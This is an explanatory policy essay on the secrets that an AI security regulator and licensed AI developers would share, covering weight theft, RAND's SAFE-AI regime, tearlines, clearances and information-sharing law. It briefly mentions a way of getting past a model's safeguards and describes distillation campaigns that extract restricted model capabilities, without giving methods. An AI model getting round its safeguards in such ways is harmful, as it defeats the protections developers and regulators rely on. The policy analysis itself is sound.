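# Sensitive Information Shared Between an AI Security Regulator and the Companies It Licenses

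## What an AI security regulator and its licensees would need to tell each other

An AI security regulator is a public body with the power to set security requirements for companies that develop advanced AI models and to check that they meet them. If the law lets a company develop or deploy certain models only while it satisfies the regulator, the company is a licensee, much like the operator of a nuclear power station. Each side then has to share secrets with the other. The regulator cannot judge a company's defences without knowing them in detail, including their weak points. The company is unlikely to keep out a foreign intelligence service unless it knows something about how that service works, and much of that knowledge is in classified government files.

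The United States already has rules on classified information, nuclear security details and public access to government records. These rules would shape any exchange between an AI regulator and its licensees, although their drafters had other industries in mind.

### Model weights and the case for a licence

Training an AI model produces its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights, describes them as the combined product of everything costly about a model, including the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though newer models have long since cost more. A thief can use a copied model without paying for training, but needs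 the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that engineers choose before training, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

A company that sells access to its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests and watch for abuse, but it cannot do either for a copy on someone else's computers. A government with such a copy could remove the safeguards, use the model for hacking or weapons research, and study it for flaws to use against organisations that rely on the original. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, judged that leading American models were vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could quickly adapt them for its own purposes.

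RAND counts one known leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both apparently leaked through outsiders the company had given access to, with no foreign spies involved. Two such cases are a poor measure of the threat from states, but they are relevant to regulators, who would also be outsiders with access.

The economic argument for a licence is that the public would bear most of the harm from a theft, so a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing one. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, makes this argument and compares four approaches. Government-enforced rules score best on security and compliance but worst on the burden for industry, and strict requirements could shut out small firms. A licence would make sense only where developers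 keep their weights private, because once a company has published its weights, guarding the remaining copies achieves nothing.

No such licence exists in the United States as of December 2026, and the nearest federal instruments are voluntary. In September the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the administration prefers working with the companies to regulating them. Six signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A White House task force also plans a system for reporting breaches and hacks, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day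 clock*. A June executive order created a voluntary review of models before release, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). California is still implementing the frontier AI transparency law that Ziosi (2026) examines in *Trust but Verify*. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to protect model weights from theft and tampering, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Neither state law is a licence. Congress has enacted none of the three proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count as serious in *The strongest AI bills yet*: the FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act, and the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. One of the SAFE AI Act draft's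 sponsors complains that companies now "write their own rules", as quoted in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

### RAND's SAFE-AI regime, step by step

Mitch and colleagues describe in detail a government-enforced regime called SAFE-AI, which predates and is separate from the bill of nearly the same name. They drew on interviews with experts and on seven existing US regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health records. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, now evaluates models by agreement with their developers. Under SAFE-AI, Congress would turn it into an institute with power to inspect and punish. They call this a "compliance regime" rather than a licence, but it works like one. The institute approves a company's security plan,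 and after severe or repeated violations it can halt the training or deployment of frontier models until the company fixes the problem.

Larkfield AI is a fictional company that serves as an example here. It keeps the weights of its newest model in two data centres and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. That puts Larkfield in the highest of SAFE-AI's three risk tiers, where a company must plan its defence against foreign states. Larkfield's 200-page security plan contains network diagrams, a list of the jobs that give access to the weights and the rules that trigger an alarm. Page 140 describes an old maintenance connection into one of the data centres, a weakness that Larkfield cannot fix for six months.

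Under SAFE-AI, Larkfield would deal with the institute, and with testers from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in roughly this order:

| Step | What happens | Sensitive material that changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and self-assessment | The company reports its training runs through a secure portal | Estimated computing operations, type of model, source of the computing power |
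| Risk tier | The institute assigns a tier according to training compute | Nothing new |
| Security plan | The company assesses weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staffing and suppliers, then writes a plan for meeting the standards | The whole plan goes to the institute |
| Review and approval | Institute staff judge the plan against the standards | Nothing new, but more people read the plan |
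| Inspection | Inspectors visit sites, interview staff and executives, and compare practice with the plan | The inspectors take away notes and write findings |
| Penetration test | NSA or CISA testers attack the company's systems as an adversary would | Test results go to the institute |
| Continuing reports | The company reports serious incidents within 72 hours and lesser ones every quarter, and scans its network regularly | Incident reports, scan results, figures on detection and response times |
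| Correction | The institute lists failings and sets deadlines | A corrective action plan goes to the company |

A company's tier determines how much documentation it must produce. A company whose training runs fall between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations writes a plan to meet baseline standards and undergoes yearly audits. A company below that range registers its models and certifies its own compliance. Mitch and colleagues offer the thresholds as illustrations and treat compute as a proxy for what a model can do. A developer that reached the same capability with less compute would land in a lower tier, and the institute would know less about how the developer protects equally valuable weights.

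The institute would publish some of what it learns. Each year it would report on common security gaps without naming companies. It could also name a company that failed to comply and describe the violation.

### What an attacker would gain from a company's documents

None of these documents contains the weights, so a thief who obtains Larkfield's plan still has to break in to steal them. The harm depends on how much easier the plan makes the break-in.

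Larkfield's plan would probably make a long intrusion a good deal easier. Much of the work in such an intrusion is finding out where the target keeps what matters, who can reach it and what sets off an alarm. The plan would spare an attacker most of that work, and its list of jobs with access would help them choose whom to bribe, threaten or impersonate. Even an old copy would be useful, because companies rebuild their networks slowly.

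Audit findings are shorter and, page for page, more dangerous, because they record where practice falls short of the plan. A corrective action plan adds repair dates, which would tell a reader how long each gap was likely to stay open. Mitch and colleagues suggest 90 days to repair a moderate failing and 30 for a critical one. Penetration test results would help a thief even more directly, since they describe a route that has already worked. They become less useful once the company closes the route, although other companies with the same software or supplier may still have it open. Scan results, which identify machines with known faults, similarly lose value as the faults are fixed.

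Incident reports would mostly help an attacker who is already inside. A 72-hour limit would often require Larkfield to report before its investigators knew how far the intruder had got. If the intruder could read the regulator's mail, he would learn that Larkfield had noticed him, and perhaps which of his footholds it had missed. Figures on detection and response times would show him how quickly he needed to copy several terabytes of weights. Registration data reveals the least, though it shows who has trained the largest models and on whose computers.

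If the plan leaked, the damage would come mainly from the details of known weaknesses, alarm rules and the people with access. It would be worst if the plan reached a competent attacker without a major state's resources, since a major state's best hackers might map most of Larkfield's network unaided. Engineers have held since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs stated the principle for military ciphers, that a good defence should survive the enemy's knowledge of its design. That principle doesn't cover page 140, which describes a defect and its location. RAND accepts that AI companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders, but also argues that policymakers need to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security. That is hard to do from a summary that omits the awkward parts.

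### What an attacker would gain from the government's warnings

Nearly all the information in SAFE-AI's steps goes from the company to the government. Mitch and colleagues treat intelligence sharing separately, as a form of voluntary cooperation. Yet one standard they suggest would require a company to stop sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering its weights, and that can hardly work without intelligence sharing. Larkfield cannot design adequate defenses if it has to guess what those attackers can do.

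The simplest thing the government could send is a warning that a foreign service is interested in Larkfield, or in the firm that makes its storage hardware. If the foreign service saw the warning, it would know that the United States had discovered its operation, and would abandon or disguise it. It would also try to work out how the Americans found out. A date or phrase in the warning might point to one intercepted channel or one informant, and losing that source could harm the government far more than preventing a theft at Larkfield would help it.

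Details of attackers' methods, such as the internet addresses they use and the software faults they exploit, carry less of this risk when investigators could have found them at any of several victims. An attacker who sees the list still learns which tools to retire. CSET acknowledges that some intelligence is too sensitive to share at all because it could reveal classified sources or methods. It suggests that agencies can still pass on what they have learned from running their own secure facilities. That advice exposes no source, but it doesn't tell Larkfield who is planning to attack it.

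Concerns about particular people are the hardest to pass on, but companies need to hear them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing it expects more applicants with false identities, and warned that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. The company has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own employees, but even a vigilant employer cannot see a foreign service's messages.

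Suppose the FBI learns from an intercepted message that a foreign service has approached an engineer on Larkfield's storage team. Larkfield needs the name soon. If the name leaked, the foreign service could withdraw its recruit and look for the channel that gave the recruit away. Even without a leak, the service might realize its recruit had been discovered if Larkfield cut off the engineer's access. The engineer may also have turned the approach down, in which case the warning casts suspicion on someone who did nothing wrong.

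### Public records, classification and clearance

Giving a document to the regulator can expose it to public records requests. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and the requester can challenge a refusal in court. FOIA does not apply to private companies, so nobody can use it to request Larkfield's plan while only Larkfield holds it. Once Larkfield submits the plan to the regulator, it will ordinarily be an agency record, and a foreign agent can request it as easily as a journalist can. The regulator may then refuse only if an exemption applies.

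By contrast, US officials classify information according to the damage to national security they expect from its disclosure: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Only authorized officials can classify information, and only if the government owns, produces or controls it. The FBI's warning would therefore be classified before Larkfield heard of it. Larkfield's staff wrote the security plan about the company's own buildings and networks, so it would not start out classified, even if its loss might do as much harm.

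A person normally needs a security clearance to read classified information. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust the person with material up to a given level. Under the need-to-know rule, the person must also need the particular information for a specific task, so an official with a Top Secret clearance cannot browse Top Secret files at will. If the regulator applied the same rule to security plans, an inspector who worked only on another company would never see page 140. These rules make the FBI's warning harder to act on. Larkfield's head of security has a clearance and can learn the engineer's name. The manager who controls access to the storage system has no clearance, so the head of security cannot tell her why one of her engineers has to lose that access this afternoon.

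## How government passes threat intelligence to AI developers

Larkfield's head of security has read the FBI's warning about the storage engineer, but the manager who controls the engineer's access has not. Intelligence agencies often solve this problem by writing a tearline, a version of a report at a lower classification that more people can read without learning where the information came from. The name comes from paper reports, where the sanitised text sat below a printed line so that a reader could tear it off and pass it on.

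A tearline would be of little help to the manager. The FBI could tell her that a foreign service is interested in people who run storage systems at AI companies, and she could review the whole team's access, but she wouldn't know whose access mattered. If the FBI added the engineer's name, sharing the tearline would be nearly as risky as sharing the original. Tearlines work better when the facts a defender needs have little to do with the source.

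### From an intercepted message to a changed defence

Mitch and colleagues use phishing to show how government could send a tearline to AI companies and get information back. In phishing, attackers send emails that trick staff into giving up passwords or installing hostile software. This example might apply to Larkfield as follows.

The NSA intercepts messages in which a foreign service's hackers discuss sending fake conference invitations to AI researchers. Its analysts write a Top Secret report that quotes the messages. They also write a tearline, a version that omits the messages, their date and the name of the foreign service. It keeps the web addresses in the invitations, a description of the software the links install, and the kind of employee the hackers are targeting. The NSA sends the tearline to the agency that leads the government's dealings with AI companies, which forwards it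 to the security team at each developer.

Larkfield's team searches its email and network records for the addresses. It finds that eleven employees received the invitation and one laptop contacted the hackers' server, and it reports this to the lead agency. A competitor reports that it found nothing, which also helps to show how widespread the campaign is. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and passes the result to the intelligence agencies, whose analysts learn that the campaign has got further than the intercepts suggested. Because Larkfield saw signs of the attack, the lead agency sends it more detail about what the software does once it is running. Larkfield wipes the laptop and starts requiring anyone with access to the weights to sign in with a physical security key, which a fake website can't copy.

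The agency that collected the intelligence decides how much of it to include in the tearline. Each detail it deletes makes the warning safer to send but harder to use. For example, Larkfield doesn't know that a state is behind the invitations, so it might treat them as ordinary crime and stop investigating once it has cleaned the laptop.

### Strategic, operational and tactical intelligence

The phishing addresses are tactical intelligence in the scheme that Mitch and colleagues use. Tactical intelligence is time-sensitive, and a security team can act on it within hours. Operational intelligence describes an attacker's campaign and methods. Given a profile of a group that breaks into AI companies through their data-centre contractors, Larkfield's managers could decide which connections to rebuild. Strategic intelligence covers long-term threats and is mainly for executives. If the agencies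 judged that a foreign government had made stealing model weights a national priority, Larkfield's board might approve a far larger security budget.

An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often obtain themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. Secrecy probably explains part of the imbalance. A judgement about a foreign government's priorities may rest on a few well-placed sources, and disclosing the judgement alone could reveal to that government how much the United States knows.

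### What each channel allows a company to do

The channels differ in how much they reveal and in whom the recipient may tell:

| Channel | What the recipient can do | Whom the recipient may tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | Search for the listed signs of attack and change defences | Anyone |
| Unclassified tearline or restricted notice | The same, often sooner and with more detail | Whoever the marking allows, often only colleagues who need it |
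| One-time classified briefing | Hear an assessment and make decisions in light of it | Only people with a clearance and a need to know |
| Clearance for one employee | Read classified reports regularly, usually at a government site | Only people with a clearance and a need to know |
| Facility clearance | Keep approved classified material on the company's premises | Cleared employees with a need to know |
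| Secure room | Read and discuss the most sensitive intelligence | Only people with approval for that particular material |

The marking on an unclassified notice often comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention among security teams. A notice marked TLP:RED is for its individual recipients only. Recipients may share a TLP:AMBER notice with colleagues and clients who need to know, a TLP:GREEN notice with their wider professional community, and a TLP:CLEAR notice with anyone. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, 2026) is marked TLP:CLEAR, so Larkfield could forward it to a supplier or post it online.

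A one-time briefing suits an urgent matter when the people who must decide have no clearance. In April 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of US bank executives and briefed them by secure video link at more than 40 of its field offices. It told them who was behind a long series of attacks on their websites. After such a briefing, an executive can approve new spending or order a review, but can't tell uncleared staff why.

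To keep classified documents on its own premises, a company needs a facility clearance, which is a government finding about the company as a whole. The rules are in 32 CFR Part 117, the federal regulation on how private companies handle classified information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that it needs access, usually for a classified contract. The company's most senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats also need personal clearances.

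Before it grants a facility clearance, the government reviews the company for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company declares its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. If a foreign investor has a minority stake and a board seat, the company may satisfy the government by signing an agreement that keeps the investor's director away from classified matters. A foreign owner with control may have to hand its voting rights to government-approved US citizens. Leading AI developers have raised money from Gulf state investment funds, so their reviews could be slow.

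A facility clearance still does not cover the most sensitive intelligence, which people may read only in a specially built room called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), where they can't bring their phones. Mitch and colleagues note that Google already handles classified data, while newer AI companies may lack the facilities.

Foreign staff usually can't read classified intelligence, because only US citizens can hold a security clearance. The government can give a non-citizen with rare skills a limited access authorisation, but this goes no higher than Secret and covers only specified information. AI companies recruit worldwide, so some of the people who best understand a company's systems can't read the intelligence about threats to those systems. If the head of Larkfield's training systems is Canadian, his cleared colleagues have to ask him for a change without telling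 him why. He may design a poor fix because he doesn't know what it has to stop, or he may wonder whether they suspect him. Larkfield can't easily avoid this by hiring only citizens, since US law restricts employers from preferring citizens to permanent residents unless a law or government contract requires it. A good tearline would let the Canadian do his job, so the government has reason to write one even for a company with plenty of cleared staff.

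### What the agencies told AI companies in 2026

The best-documented warnings of 2026 are about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can do this by sending a rival's model a very large number of questions and training on the answers, without breaking into the rival's systems or accessing the model's weights. The US agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, but they object when companies use it at industrial scale to extract capabilities that the model's owner restricts.

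OpenAI and Anthropic made the accusation publicly before the agencies did. Early in the year, both said that firms based in China, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, were running large distillation campaigns against their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised in a memo to share information about foreign distillation attempts with US companies and help them coordinate their defences, Security Management reported. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry China's AI companies.

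The NSA, FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on 8 September naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The advisory was marked TLP:CLEAR, and WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for water utilities, passed it on to its members two days later in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

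OpenAI and Anthropic probably learned little from the accusation itself, since they had already named three of the six firms. A developer can also look for distillation in its own usage logs, so the agencies may well have got much of their evidence from the companies. The advisory would have been more useful to a developer that hadn't checked its logs, or that couldn't tell a distillation campaign from heavy use by an ordinary customer.

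Less is public about how the agencies help companies protect their weights and staff. According to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. On 8 December the NSA said in a statement that it was working with AI companies on a collective defence, and that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency denying reports that it was slowing down technology. According to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency didn't say whether it had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, as news reports that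 week had claimed. The statement doesn't specify which companies receive intelligence, how often they receive it, or whether the intelligence has stopped any thefts.

If the reports about cryptography are right, the NSA wants something from the companies as well as offering them help. That doesn't necessarily make its warnings less accurate, but a company that relies on the NSA for intelligence it can't get elsewhere could be reluctant to refuse the agency's requests.

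### The CIA's briefings on Chinese AI

On the day of the NSA's statement, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA was giving leading US AI companies some top-secret intelligence and analysis about China's AI work. The *Post*, quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026), said the aim was to help US firms "maintain their lead over China". ПРАЙМ's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the report, says unnamed officials told the *Post* that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and that the CIA had set up a special unit for the purpose.

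These briefings seem to go well beyond warnings. If the CIA tells Larkfield that a Chinese intelligence service plans to recruit its engineers, Larkfield can use the information only to protect itself. But it can use a CIA description of a Chinese company's secret training method to build a better model and win customers. Some intelligence serves both purposes. If Larkfield learned that a Chinese company was stuck on a particular problem, it would know which of its own files a thief would want most, and also where it is ahead of a competitor.

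According to the *Post*, the briefings appear to break a long-standing policy that US spy agencies don't give foreign trade secrets to American companies for commercial advantage. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, stated that policy in 2013. In 2014 President Obama put part of it into Presidential Policy Directive 28, which allowed agencies to collect foreign companies' trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies, not to give US companies a competitive advantage. President Biden kept the rule in a 2022 order that replaced most of the directive.

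Clapper's statement covers the briefings more directly than the two presidential documents do. Those documents are about signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, whereas many of the CIA's secrets come from human sources. They also restrict why an agency may collect a trade secret, so an agency that collected one to understand China's military prospects, and only later decided to tell a US company, could argue that it had followed the text. That argument would be harder to reconcile with Clapper's statement, which was about handing intelligence over.

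*The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), an essay that calls for the United States to drop the ban, gives three reasons the ban once made sense. Giving secrets to selected firms would distort the market, the government itself sponsored most of the technology that mattered to national security, and the United States had more secrets to lose than to gain if commercial spying became normal. The essay says that private companies now develop much of the technology that national security depends on, and that other countries never stopped spying on American companies. It cites a count of 224 Chinese-sponsored espionage incidents against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology.

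The essay reasonably argues that national security and commerce have become harder to separate, and AI is probably the clearest example. But its point about private companies strengthens an old objection. When five firms compete for the same customers, an agency that briefs some of them affects who wins. Whether the CIA has broken the policy depends on what it tells them, which is not public. An analysis of how many chips China has would be easy to defend, but a Chinese company's unpublished algorithm is close to what Clapper said the agencies did not share.

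### Does more sharing make companies safer?

CSET calls two-way sharing between companies and government agencies a well-established best practice, though there is less evidence that it improves security than that phrase implies. Mitch and colleagues recommend more sharing, but they also report complaints that the government's information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies have to deal with too many agencies. Their sources for these complaints are an interview with one industry expert and a 2015 Congressional Research Service report, which can't show how common the problems are at AI companies.

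A 2019 survey, which Mitch and colleagues also cite, covered security staff who already used threat intelligence at organisations in the United States and Britain. Only 17% called industry sharing groups their main source, and between 15% and 18% named a government programme. Government warnings may still be valuable to the rest, because a company can buy most of its intelligence from a commercial supplier and still depend on the NSA for a warning that no supplier could give.

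Audits by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security offer firmer evidence. The inspector general examined Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that passes technical signs of attack, such as hostile internet addresses, between the government and other organisations. In 2020 the inspector general found that participation and the volume of data had grown, but that the department had made limited progress on quality. Many entries lacked the context a defender would need to act on them. In 2024 the inspector general found that the number of indicators moving through the system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Officials blamed the loss of a major federal contributor, which had left over security concerns.

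The audits show that a government's sharing system can move a lot of data without helping companies much, and can depend heavily on one supplier. They did not measure how many break-ins the system prevented, and nearly all the data it shared was tactical. A tailored warning like the one about the conference invitations might help far more. But more sharing can also do harm, because a security team has limited time. Mitch and colleagues warn that surplus information can cause a team to miss the items that would have revealed an attack. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, made a similar point to Congress when he asked for "signal rather than volume" (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

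Larkfield would therefore gain more from telling the agencies what it needs than from receiving everything they have. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with that conversation. The conversation also lets the government check whether its warnings work by asking each company what it changed after receiving one.

### Which companies hear the warnings

Some AI companies are much better placed than others to receive intelligence. Google and Microsoft already take part in classified sharing, according to Mitch and colleagues. Other developers are gaining some of the same access by hiring former intelligence officers, and Constantin notes that OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. These hires know whom to call in government, and the government can often restore a recent clearance faster than it can grant a new one. A start-up with 60 employees may have no one cleared to receive a classified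 report and no secure room to read it in.

The known channels also reach different companies. The Frontier Model Forum has six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), all of which have joined its voluntary agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. xAI is not a member, but it is on the *Post*'s list of companies that the CIA briefs. Amazon and Microsoft are not on that list, though it may be incomplete.

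When sharing is voluntary, agencies can choose which companies to trust. Under a licence, that discretion would be hard to defend if the government required Larkfield to keep out a foreign intelligence service, told three of Larkfield's competitors but not Larkfield how that service works, and then penalised Larkfield for failing. A regulator could reduce the problem by giving every company in the highest tier the same basic briefing and sharing more only when a threat concerned a particular company.

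Under the sponsorship rule, a developer without a classified contract may have no agency to sponsor its clearance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of five federal bodies that oversee classified information in private industry, can grant facility clearances to its own licensees. Congress could give an AI regulator the same power. The foreign-ownership review would still exclude some companies, and the regulator would have to rely on tearlines to share intelligence with them.

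### The 2015 Act and the proposed sharing centres

Companies also have to share information with the government and each other, but their lawyers may object because reporting an attack can invite lawsuits from customers and exchanging information with competitors can raise antitrust questions. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, though it is separate from the agency CISA) removes much of this risk by providing an antitrust exemption and protecting companies from liability when they share signs of attack and defensive measures in the ways it sets out. Companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The Act also required federal agencies to write procedures for sharing classified signs of attack with people outside government who hold security clearances.

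Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the Act has lapsed several times in the past two years and survived on short extensions. A House bill introduced on 8 December 2026, three days before the Act was due to expire, would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, counts 35 industry groups pressing Congress to keep the liability protections. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that industry groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill.

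The Trump administration also supports a multiyear renewal. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to replace Paul as chair. If the Act lapses, information that companies shared while it was in force keeps its protection, but they would have to weigh the legal risk of each new report.

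Even if the Act were permanent, AI companies might still have unanswered questions. Its definitions suit an internet address better than a method for extracting a model's capabilities, and Mitch and colleagues recommend that Congress clarify that the Act covers weaknesses specific to AI. Meserole asked for guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government.

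Many industries share threat information through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects reports from its members and circulates what it learns. The information technology industry has one, but as of 2025 developers of advanced AI models had none of their own. The Trump administration proposed an AI-ISAC in its July 2025 plan for AI, but it does not appear to have opened by December 2026. In his June testimony, Meserole advised Congress to strengthen the channels that companies already use, including those of the Frontier Model Forum, because this would be quicker than creating new institutions. His organisation runs one of those channels, so it has an interest in what Congress decides. But Mitch and colleagues, who have no such stake, also warn that companies have ignored several earlier government platforms. They suggest a special group for AI developers within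 the existing information technology ISAC.

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes an AI threat fusion centre. Fusion centres, which US states set up in large numbers after the attacks of September 2001, combine information from different organisations so that analysts can see what no single organisation could. Hersman is concerned mainly with the misuse of AI models, especially in biology, and less with the theft of weights. Companies know what their models can do, while the government knows which hostile groups are trying to acquire dangerous capabilities and keeps that knowledge highly classified. There are established channels for sharing unclassified information about hacking, but she writes that none exist between government and the AI industry for biological threats.

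Hersman's example of what happens without a fusion centre is the government's order of 12 June 2026, which forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision and described the problem behind it as a narrow way of getting past the model's safeguards. The company restored access on 30 June after an agreement with the government. Hersman argues that the two sides had no shared set of facts and improvised the rules, and that the episode left little trust between them. A fusion centre could have given them common facts earlier, but it would not have settled who had the final say. A company might also hesitate to send its worst findings to a centre whose members include the people who can order a model off the market.

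### Should the body that warns also punish?

A licensing regulator would face that difficulty every day. Larkfield's search after the phishing tearline might show, for example, that the hackers got into the laptop because the company had delayed introducing the security keys it had promised in its security plan. The government would want to know, since other developers may have made the same mistake. But if the lead agency is also the regulator, Larkfield would be sending it evidence of a violation. Under SAFE-AI, the regime that Mitch and colleagues outline, repeated failure to adopt core protections could cost between $500,000 and $10 million, so Larkfield's lawyers would want to approve the report's wording.

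Penalties for failing to report incidents have limited use. Mitch and colleagues suggest fines of $100,000 to $500,000 for late incident reports, which would give Larkfield a reason to report a break-in it knows about. But a fine can't make the company search hard for break-ins or volunteer that it narrowly escaped one. A warning system needs those reports most, and a nervous company can easily withhold them.

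There is a case for having the same agency share threat intelligence and enforce security rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects and fines nuclear plants, but it also passes them threat information and uses intelligence to set the design basis threat, the description of the attacker that each plant must be able to defend against. A regulator that never sees the intelligence might require protection against outdated methods of attack. Companies also complain already about the number of agencies that contact them, and splitting the work would add another. The nuclear example is only a partial guide, because a nuclear plant seldom discovers that a foreign intelligence service has been on its site for a month, whereas AI companies may learn of intrusions late and have a good deal of freedom in how they describe them.

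Aviation has tested the opposite arrangement. In 1975 the US aviation regulator set up a confidential scheme for reporting safety problems, and the following year it handed the scheme to NASA because it expected pilots to be more candid with a body that couldn't punish them. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty, and the scheme has since received well over a million reports. This suggests that separation encourages reporting, but pilots mostly report honest mistakes, while an AI company reporting a break-in may also worry about its share price, its customers and its leaders' reputation. CSET expects reputational concerns to make AI companies hesitate to report incidents, and those concerns would remain even if no regulator saw the reports. Companies might also worry about whether the government can keep a report secret, given that suspected Chinese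 hackers have reached US intelligence networks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

The 2015 Act already partly separates information sharing from enforcement. Government bodies may not use the signs of attack that companies share under the Act to take enforcement action against those companies' lawful activities, though a regulator responsible for cybersecurity may use them to write new rules. This protects the web address that Larkfield reports, but it is much less clear that it would protect an account of why the laptop was vulnerable. The protection covers new reports only while Congress keeps the Act in force.

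An AI regulator should probably receive mandatory reports, while a different agency sends warnings and receives voluntary reports in return. The warning agency could tell the regulator about common weaknesses without naming companies. Mitch and colleagues suggest that CISA or the NSA may suit intelligence work better than the Commerce Department office that would become the SAFE-AI institute. CSET instead suggests that sensitive reports could go to that office or to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls and can fine the companies that would report to it.

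SAFE-AI would complicate the separation, because its penetration testers also come from the NSA and CISA. If an engineer at Larkfield spoke openly to the NSA about the phishing campaign in March, NSA testers might arrive in April to look for the weakness she had described. The institute could avoid this by using one agency for tests and the other for warnings, or by barring testers from seeing voluntary reports. Congress would also need to write an exception for emergencies, because if Larkfield told the warning agency that someone was currently copying its weights, the agency could hardly keep this from the regulator.

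## Safeguards Information: the nuclear rule for protecting licensees' security plans

Larkfield keeps a copy of its security plan, whichever agency receives it. Its engineers work from the plan, its auditors have read parts of it, and the firm that runs one of its data centres has the pages about that building. A secrecy law that bound only government officials would leave all of those copies unprotected. US nuclear law deals with this problem through Safeguards Information (SGI), a category of unclassified information about nuclear security that both companies and officials must protect.

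### Why the government can't simply classify the plan

Larkfield's plan wouldn't start out classified, because Larkfield's staff wrote it for the company's own use. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs most classification, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it.

The plan would probably meet the order's other conditions. An authorised official could describe the damage disclosure would do, and the order's list of subjects includes vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure related to national security.

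The regulator could classify what its own inspectors write about page 140, which describes the old maintenance connection, and it could argue that it controls the copy in its files. Under the order, a licensee that writes something it believes should be classified protects the document and sends it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. But the order defines "information" as material that the government owns, produces or controls, so this procedure doesn't cover a purely private document. The regulator might mark its copy of page 140 Secret while Larkfield's copy remained an ordinary company document.

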